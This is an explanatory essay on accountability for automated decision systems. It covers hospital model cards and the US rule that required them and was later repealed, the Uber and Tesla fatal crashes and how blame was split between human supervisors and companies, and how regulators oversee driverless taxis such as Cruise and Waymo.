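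But inputs within the tested range can still be unfamiliar if they combine ordinary values in unusual ways or if the meaning of a measurement has changed. The developer may also leave out a factor that turns out to matter. The stopping rule covers some of these failures because it depends on patients' outcomes, so no one needs to have predicted the cause.

### Blame and readership

Companies can use model cards to shift blame, as they can with warnings. A company could list dozens of limits, sell the model anyway and point to the card when a nurse relies on a wrong score. The many disclaimers in the 2022 cards suggest this worry is realistic.

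Here too, responsibility should depend on who could act on the information. The hospital's informatics officer has time to read in the card that the model was never tested on pregnant patients, and can have their scores hidden. A nurse on a night shift sees only the score, so the hospital bears more responsibility if it leaves those scores on the screen. A developer who knows that a customer plans to use the model outside its tested range should still bear some responsibility, even if the card mentions the limit. A specific card can also count against the developer, since it shows what the company knew and when.

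That creates an incentive to write as little as possible. Buyers can counter it by treating each blank field as "not tested" and refusing to use the model on the patients that field covers until someone supplies results.

Model cards may also go unread. Chae and colleagues discuss research on mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, which often fail to inform their intended readers. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, and they favour short cards over exhaustive ones. This is a fair reply for a hospital's informatics team, but not for patients or most clinicians.

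Some of the fields can be useful even if nobody reads them at the bedside. Software can withhold a score when an input falls outside the tested range, much as Mavračić's policy card sends a patient with no recorded vital signs to a clinician. The change log can help an investigator even if nobody opened it before the harm occurred.

### Cost and honesty

Liang's colleague spent 40 minutes on each card, which covered only the writing. Testing a model under several distribution shifts takes much longer. Yang and colleagues warn that documentation could burden small hospitals and draw staff away from patient care. They suggest matching the requirements to a system's autonomy and potential for harm. Small hospitals could also pool their cases for testing.

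A completed card may still be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommended outside audits as well. Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they could pick ones that make the product look good. Precise standard definitions would let customers repeat the tests. A hospital reading the sepsis entry could ask for the 200 stored cases, or assemble its own, and run them through the model before signing a contract.

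## The American rule that required model cards for hospital software, and its repeal

For almost two years, American hospitals have been able to get some of this information without negotiating for it. In December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule, known as HTI-1, that required developers to supply a form of model card with many of the predictive tools in hospital record systems. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. HHS repealed the requirement in October 2026, and the repeal takes effect on December 28.

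### Which software the rule covered

HTI-1 worked through a certification programme for electronic health records that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, launched in 2010. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes, so a developer who stays out will find it hard to sell to them. When it issued the rule, HHS (2023) said that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified software.

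The rule applied to "predictive decision support interventions", meaning software that supports decisions by using relationships learned from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores both counted. DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes Significant Changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition did not depend on a tool's level of risk, so the rule covered low-risk tools too.

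According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty to provide a model card covered tools supplied as part of certified software. It did not cover models that a hospital had built itself or bought from another company. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that these models were excluded even if they used data from the certified record system or delivered their results there. A hospital could therefore have a card for its built-in sepsis alert and none for a separate tool running on the same patients.

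### What developers had to disclose

ONC listed 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. Developers had to describe them in plain language, either on the screen itself or through a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) runs from the tool's funding to its fairness. These are the attributes that bear most on unfamiliar inputs:

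| Attributes | What the developer had to describe | How a hospital could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use and known risks | Tasks, settings and patients for which it advised against the tool; known limitations | Turn the tool off for those patients |
| Training data | Whom the data included and excluded; how relevant the data were to the intended setting | Compare its own patients with them |
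| External validation | Who tested the tool on data from another source, where, and with what results | See whether accuracy held up elsewhere |
| Monitoring | How, and how often, anyone checks the tool's accuracy over time | Find out whether anyone would notice a later decline |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | Plan when to repeat local tests |

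Developers could list only the risks they knew about, so the training data entries were more useful for spotting failures that nobody had predicted.

External validation offered the best evidence, but ONC let developers mark those results as unavailable, so a tool could comply even if nobody had tested it outside the developer's own data. A purchasing team could at least see from such an entry that it was buying a product without external test results.

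HTI-1 also imposed a separate risk-management duty, which required developers to analyse and reduce risks to a tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Robustness here means that a tool keeps working when conditions change, so the duty covered distribution shift at least in general terms. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists among the repealed requirements certification audits of how developers monitored their models for drift and a duty to keep the attributes up to date.

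Neither duty set a minimum level of performance. A developer could have disclosed an AUROC of 0.63, the figure Michigan's researchers found for Epic's original sepsis model, and kept its certification. The rule also let developers choose their own accuracy measures, so a developer could report the AUROC and omit the share of alerts that were correct. It did not require tools to detect unfamiliar inputs or abstain. The software's users had access to the disclosed information, but the rule did not extend that access to patients.

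### The proposal to drop the cards

ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025, less than a year after developers had to start complying. The proposal, HTI-5, would also remove or revise many of the programme's other certification rules. In total, it would remove 34 of the 60 criteria and revise seven. ONC estimated that these changes would save developers 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average, according to Digital Health Insights.

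The California Department of Justice (2026) answered each of ONC's reasons for removing the cards in a letter from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. ONC had argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there was "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or changed one. It had also found no research showing that the cards helped hospitals evaluate AI. It expected that removing them would encourage innovation, and it cited developers' complaint that other companies selling similar tools faced no such requirement.

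That complaint was fair. A health-record company had to write a card for its own sepsis alert, while a rival that sold one separately did not. But hospitals gain nothing from equal treatment if neither product needs a card. Bonta objected to setting standards by the "lowest common denominator" and argued that cards can help innovation by making test results easier to share. That would help a small developer with a better tool, because buyers could compare its results with the market leader's.

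Bonta's main evidence came from an inquiry into hospital algorithms that began in August 2022. Many of the hospitals that replied had relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally could not see how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data without checking the effect. The inquiry shows that hospitals needed information, but it began before HTI-1 existed, so it provides little evidence about whether the cards met that need.

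Bonta accepted that some hospitals might struggle with the cards and that some cards might be inadequate or misleading. The letter cites a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health care AI company over false claims about its products as evidence of the second risk. He proposed revising the cards.

### What the final rule kept and removed

HHS released the final version of HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34 and revises seven, but it repeals both the source attributes for predictive tools and the risk-management duty. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, the rule takes effect on December 28, and three of its amendments take effect on January 1, 2027.

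A large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Supporters of removal included the companies that had to write the cards. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record software developers, welcomed the final rule in general terms, but its statement does not mention the cards.

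In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Nonalgorithmic summarises the agency's case against the model cards in three points: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

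HHS puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The figure covers all 21 changes to the criteria, so it overstates what developers will save by not writing cards. It also doesn't show how much of that work hospitals will now have to do themselves. If 50 hospitals each investigate a tool that one developer could have described once, the total cost may rise even though the developer's cost falls.

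### Who the readers were

Clinicians probably seldom read the cards, but some commenters replied that the real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who decide whether a tool is used at all. This view fits the certification criterion, under which "a limited set of identified users" choose which tools to activate.

HHS had invited the criticism, however, by saying when it announced HTI-1 in 2023 that the rule would let clinical users assess the algorithms behind their decisions. ONC's claim in 2025 also covered administrators, so a reply would have to show that committees read the cards, not just that they were the intended readers.

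There is little evidence on whether hospitals want or use model cards. Bonta cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents said AI transparency was important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards, and people can value information without using it. The coalition also introduced its own cards at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. That is better evidence of demand, but it does not show that any hospital rejected a tool or limited its use because of a card.

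ONC's position is no better supported. Hospitals seldom publish what their purchasing committees read, so public evidence would likely be scarce even if every committee used the cards. There had also been less than a year to collect evidence. Developers could have provided some by counting how often hospital staff opened the cards.

Even an accurate count of the people who read model cards could understate the cards' influence. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians, and a committee of eight reads every card before a tool goes live. If nobody else opens the cards, the number of readers is only 0.4% of the number of clinicians, but those eight people decide which tools the hospital uses on all its patients. It would be more useful to count how many committees changed a decision after reading a card.

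### Whether other regulators fill the gap

ONC's argument that other regulators are responsible for safety holds only if those regulators cover the same tools and failures. Nonalgorithmic notes that the FDA's medical device review does not cover many decision-support tools in health records, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal protection that applies to them.

That rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. It could prompt a hospital to ask how a tool treats children or elderly patients, but it would not help with a new virus or a change of laboratory software, which can make a model fail for patients of every group. The duty falls on providers. As Bonta points out, they need information from developers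 to comply, and the cards were one way to get it.

ONC did accept a similar argument about privacy and security. It had proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after providers warned that they would have to verify those protections themselves. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that favours the final rule, distinguishes security, which buyers cannot easily verify, from the way a company explains its AI, which it says the market can handle. But a hospital cannot easily verify what data a developer used for training either. Small and rural hospitals told ONC that they had the least power to get privacy features written into contracts, and they are unlikely to have more when they ask for test results.

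In June 2026, HHS officials said the health sector wanted more help with governance and with evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

### What hospitals must now get by contract

After December 28, a hospital that wants to be sure of getting the 31 attributes will have to make them a term of its purchase agreement. Nonalgorithmic advises asking for them again with every update to the model. Some developers may supply them anyway. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to keep providing such documents, but that smaller developers have no obligation to do so.

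A hospital worried about silent failures has reason to ask for more than HTI-1 required:

- the words "not tested" wherever the developer has no result
- notice before each update, with results on the same stored cases before and after it
- permission to test the tool on the hospital's own patients before paying, and to share the results
- prompt notice when another customer finds a serious failure
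- the right to suspend the tool without a penalty

If a developer's statement about external validation turns out to be false, a hospital with a contract may be able to claim damages, whereas under HTI-1 the developer mainly risked its certification. But a developer with many customers can refuse these terms or add a disclaimer that cancels them. Small hospitals would do better to negotiate as a group with one standard list, which would also let them compare products. Contracts are often confidential, so an injured patient may need a court order to learn what the developer disclosed.

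Until the repeal takes effect, hospitals can save dated copies of the cards they already have. If a tool later fails on a group of patients, an old card could show whether the developer had warned against using it on them.

Monitoring also becomes the hospital's job unless the contract assigns it to the developer. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then reversed more than half of the cases it did not approve, which raised the approval rate to 84%.

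If clinicians review only the requests that the software has not approved, records of those reviews will omit the requests it approved wrongly. Logs of overridden sepsis alerts likewise omit patients whose sepsis the software missed, so a hospital still needs to check a random sample of patients who triggered no alert.

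## Two fatal crashes with a human supervising the car

Someone supervising a car may have two seconds to react, while a doctor who doubts a sepsis score usually has time to examine the patient. Elaine Herzberg died in Arizona in 2018 and Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida in 2019, in crashes involving cars that were partly or wholly under computer control. In both cars, the person in the driver's seat was looking down. Prosecutors charged the supervisor in the Arizona case, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay $243 million in the Florida case.

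### Tempe, Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber both developed and deployed the system. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its investigators had the car's logs, video of the road and the driver's seat, and records from the streaming services on Vasquez's phone.

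The car was inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which Uber allowed the system to drive. These were mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other," then predicted where the object would go.

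| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | None yet | None | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Radar detects her; the car is at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car leaves a curve, 243 feet away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | |
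| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; the software suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | First audible alert; the software plans a gradual slowdown |
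| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez turns the wheel; the car is at 39 mph |

The software had a category for pedestrians but made no provision for the possibility that they might cross away from a crosswalk. It assigned most objects a likely goal, so it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian far from a crosswalk. It could predict that person's crossing only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

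Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. A simple record of her positions, kept regardless of classification, would have shown her moving towards the car's lane.

Uber could have foreseen this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber even trained operators for such crossings, which its software could not predict, using motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

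The system reported no sensor or software fault during the trip. The repeated reclassification was a sign that something was wrong, and a designer could have used it to trigger a warning or an early slowdown. Instead, the first alert Vasquez heard came a fifth of a second before the impact.

### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they made the software delay braking for one second in an emergency. They defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, which ended early if the operator took over, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

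If the danger remained after the second was up, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay, which has drawn much of the attention, would have done little for Herzberg on its own, because most of the useful time had passed before the software recognised an emergency. Only 1.2 seconds remained, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking because its deceleration could increase at only 5 metres per second cubed. If it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how fast braking builds up to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph.

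Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented Herzberg's death. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also found that a standard car of that model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

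### Consequences for Vasquez and for Uber

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a second phone, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

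About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. The car needed another 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, so to stop in time with the same reaction, she would have needed a warning about five seconds before the impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg by then, but the software did not place her in the car's path.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's limited oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Through occasional checks between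 April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had no reprimands and had received a performance award.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, an Arizona county attorney who took over the charging decision because of a conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk (2019) gave no reasons in her letter and recommended further analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019).

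Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The defence told the judge that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by sending operators out alone, and the prosecutor replied that "the defendant had one job and one job only." The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

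Few of the failures in American hospitals left as good a record as the Tempe crash, but federal law bars people from using an NTSB report as evidence in a claim for damages. A family that did not settle would have had to get the logs from Uber and hire its own experts to interpret them.

### Key Largo, Florida

George McGee's 2019 Tesla Model S was an ordinary consumer car. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steered within a lane and controlled the speed, while the driver had to keep watching and be ready to act.

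On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving along Card Sound Road in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Benavides Leon died and her companion, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for use by a fully attentive driver on highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is an undivided two-lane rural road with several curves, unpaved shoulders and little lighting. Tesla still let drivers switch Autopilot on there, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

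The car's software limited Autopilot to 45 mph away from highways. It could therefore detect, at least roughly, that the car was on a road outside the manual's limits. Tesla used that information to cap the speed but let the driver decide whether to use Autopilot there. McGee overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator.

As the driver reached for the phone, the car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and did not brake. The collision warning and emergency braking could work at up to 90 mph, but the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the braking. The plaintiffs' expert never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated.

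McGee had received one relevant visual alert 66 seconds before the crash, a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Another appeared about 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off without a stated cause. Because both alerts were visual, they could not help McGee while he was looking at the floor.

The Tempe crash began when the system failed to recognise a person and predict her movements. In Key Largo, the sensors detected the important objects, but the system mishandled that information. In both crashes, the person in the driver's seat got no audible warning that the car was about to hit something.

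Tesla also had evidence that McGee was not paying attention. In three months of ownership he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for ignoring the system's attention warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

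### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla blamed McGee, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the crash "was caused by a distracted driver." It had good evidence. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He also agreed that stopping for signs was his job and not the car's.

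Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial anyway. She ruled that McGee's admission did not make him solely responsible, especially as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she allowed the claim of inadequate warning partly because a driver might struggle to find the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

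Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had succeeded with the same defence in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In Benavides v. Tesla, for the first time, the victims were outsiders who had not bought the car, read its manual or agreed to supervise it.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. McGee was not a defendant because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. The total award was $329 million, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Tesla has to pay all of the $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, and 33% of the $129 million in compensation, or about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of this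 compensation is for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million is for Angulo.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida, the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August, and no news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

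The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber wrote with other business groups, replies that none of these was standard in 2019, the year whose standards Florida law applies to the car. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could make cars stop needlessly and be hit from behind, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features.

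The objection about false stops is reasonable, and Uber's engineers had a similar worry. The argument about what was possible in 2019 is weaker for the other two features. The car already distinguished highways from other roads. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. By December 2018, four months before the Key Largo crash, Uber's test cars had cameras that triggered a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber's small test fleet shows that the technology existed, but not that buyers expected it.

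Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from speeding up, and drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. He might have reached for the phone in any car. The plaintiffs answered that the system had made him complacent, an argument that depends on how people behave when a machine does most of the work.

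### How well people supervise automation

Psychologists call it "automation complacency" when people watch a system less carefully once it seems to work. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving a system can make its supervisor less reliable.

In one experiment it cites, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low for others. The first group noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, and the second about 82%. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch,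 they detected these faults well whether the system's reliability was constant or variable.

Even the more reliable automation in that experiment missed about one fault in eight, so it failed far more often than a car that drives for hours without trouble. The experiment also suggests that people can watch a machine for a while if they do nothing else, which complicates the defence of Vasquez and McGee, because both had turned to a phone. But the participants watched for only half an hour in a laboratory, while Vasquez was working a night shift on a route she had already completed 73 times, and boredom is one reason people reach for a phone. Uber had also given its lone operators a second official task, recording unusual events on a tablet.

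*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports a different kind of experiment, on how observers assign blame. Participants considered imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene, killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

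Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might react too weakly to faulty automation. Their finding is relevant to the Tempe and Key Largo crashes because both the human and the machine failed in each. The jury's decision to assign Tesla 33% of the blame fits the pattern, but one verdict is poor evidence for it. McGee was speeding and looking for his phone, so a jury with no bias against humans could reasonably have given him the larger share.

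### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it, while damaging the person's reputation or taking away their liberty.

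MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* recounts that Boeing initially blamed foreign pilots for both 737 MAX crashes, although a sensor malfunction and faulty software had contributed. The pilots' manual had not mentioned that software, and Boeing told airlines about it only after the first crash, in October 2018. The first crew could not have been careless about supervising the software because they did not know it existed.

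Vasquez and McGee, like the driver with epilepsy, did know the risk, so it is hard to describe either as merely a scapegoat. Uber had trained Vasquez to look for people crossing mid-block and had banned phones. McGee understood that Autopilot did not make his car self-driving, and he had heard its attention warnings many times. Each had taken on a duty to watch and could have prevented the crash by doing so.

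That argument shows that they were at fault, but not that they alone were. A company that relies on a person's attention also has a duty to check whether that person is attentive. Both companies could check. Uber had recordings of its operators and knew that some used phones, and Tesla had a log of McGee's strikeouts. Neither Vasquez nor McGee could add a second operator, restore the emergency braking or block the system on unsuitable roads.

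Elish's idea therefore partly fits Tempe. Vasquez could have braked, but she had no control over the decisions that made her the last safeguard, and she was the one who ended up with a criminal record. Uber did not escape entirely, since it paid a settlement and lost its Arizona programme. It also made changes that the case against Vasquez could not have required, including putting a second operator in each car and making its software allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block.

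The idea fits the Key Largo crash less well. McGee had more control than Vasquez, since his foot was on the accelerator, and the jury gave him most of the fault. Tesla still owes the larger sum unless the appeal succeeds. Much of the difference comes from one case being criminal and the other civil. A criminal court had to decide whether Vasquez was guilty, and Uber's mistakes could at most reduce her sentence. The Florida jury could divide the fault by percentage, so it could find both that McGee drove recklessly and that Tesla should have made it harder for him to do so.

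## Driverless taxis: reports, permits and recalls

A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, as Vasquez did in Tempe and McGee did in Key Largo. The company that develops the software usually also runs the cars, so it answers directly to the regulators who let it use the roads. It also holds most of the evidence. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after officials learned that it had left the worst part of a crash out of its account. In 2026 California barred Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the state's freeways after its taxis repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction.

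### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, so the taxi moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

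Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software had not classified or tracked them. This was an unfamiliar input, since few training examples can have shown a person lying under the car after another vehicle had thrown them there. The decision to pull over was a more ordinary mistake, because Cruise had let its cars move after a collision without anyone checking what was underneath them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and not driven on without looking.

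Cruise met officials the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a review the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff planned to play the full video without explaining it, but a bad internet connection may have interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

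The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. These penalties, about $2.1 million in all, were for what Cruise had told officials rather than for what its car had done. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

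### How regulators control a driverless taxi

No federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on the road. In California, a company first applies to the DMV for a permit and states its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they will drive, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. It needs separate permits to test with a human driver, to test without one and to offer the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers.

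Once the cars are running, the company must report collisions in which the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021, as The Verge Today explains. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) describes a case from January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation. This system depends less than medical device reporting does on someone recognising an error, because a collision is hard to miss.

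A company that finds a safety defect must also file a recall with NHTSA, whether or not anyone has crashed. A recall can appear before a fix exists. It can also appear long after the defect has been fixed, because the company usually repairs driverless taxis by sending them new software, and Waymo, which owns its whole fleet, has no other owners to notify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covers 1,212 Waymo systems running software older than a release from the previous November.

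If reports or recalls suggest that a system is unsafe in some conditions, the DMV can suspend the permit, as it did with Cruise, or amend it to exclude those conditions, so that the company can keep operating where its record is good.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

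Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on June 8. The company began updating its 3,871 freeway-capable cars on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

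The federal recall form has fields for the cause of a defect and for any warning that precedes it. Waymo left both blank. In describing the defect, it said only that the cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. An outside engineer could not tell from this how many of the 13 cars had missed the cones and how many had detected them and driven through anyway. The first problem might require more training data and the second a change in the car's priorities.

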